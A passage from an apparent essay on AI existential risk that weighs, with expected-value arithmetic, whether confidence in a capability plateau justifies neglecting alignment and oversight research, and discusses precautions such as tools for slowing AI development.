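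Most people who expect a plateau are only fairly confident of it. Suppose that a research programme could raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 55%, and that the alignment fan's other values are right. If there is no plateau, the programme lowers P(doom) from 24% to 21.6%, a gain of 2.4 points. Before anyone knows whether there will be a plateau, the expected gain is 2.4 × (1 − t):

- 2.2 points if t is 10%;
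- 0.48 points if t is 80%;
- 0.024 points if t is 99%.

Being 80% confident instead of 10% makes the programme less than a quarter as valuable. But if doom means extinction, 0.48% of eight billion people is still about 38 million lives, without counting later generations. Even at 99% confidence, the figure is about 2 million. Someone who is 99% confident might reasonably decide that the same money would save more people elsewhere, but at 80% it would be very hard to justify ignoring the risk.

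Cappelen and colleagues add that the best strategy depends both on how likely each story is and on how much people can change its likelihood. Nobody can make a law of nature more restrictive. So even someone who considers technical plateau the most likely of the four stories should put their effort into the other three, which people can influence.

Relying on a plateau could also weaken the other stories. Grossi describes how a failed ban might do this. Research funding dried up after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which Grossi suggests may be why people still use older, less safe reactors. If a ban on AI research eventually failed, people might likewise face powerful AI with outdated methods of control. A false belief in a plateau could have the same effect by drawing money and talent away from safety research.

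Suppose that t, the chance of a plateau, is 80% and the alignment fan's other values hold. P(doom) is then 4.8%. If confidence in the plateau led people to neglect safety research, so that the chance of successful alignment fell from 50% to 30% and the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 20%, P(doom) would rise to 9%. It would be about the same with a 63% chance of a plateau if people kept up the research.

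Some precautions are worthwhile whether or not AI plateaus. Better defences for computer networks, faster vaccine development and reporting AI accidents reduce the lesser harms and would also help against extremely powerful AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in its work on AGI and global risk broadly agreed that the dangers don't depend on a single milestone, and that AI could pose significant risks even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

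Another precaution is to prepare measures that people would use only if AI kept improving. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time". Developing these tools would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI, and governments would need them at short notice if AI didn't stop improving by itself.

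Waiting to see whether a plateau holds is itself risky. Vredenburgh argues that slowly accumulating risks may never trigger precautions. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development makes the next harder to stop, because society comes to depend more on AI. They think people ought to ban further development at some level of risk, but admit that this level would be hard to recognise in practice.

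People who expect a plateau can decide in advance what would change their minds. For example, someone who believed in 2022 that language models would never learn to plan could have written down a test, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and a score that would prove them wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview would probably have reached that score in 2024.
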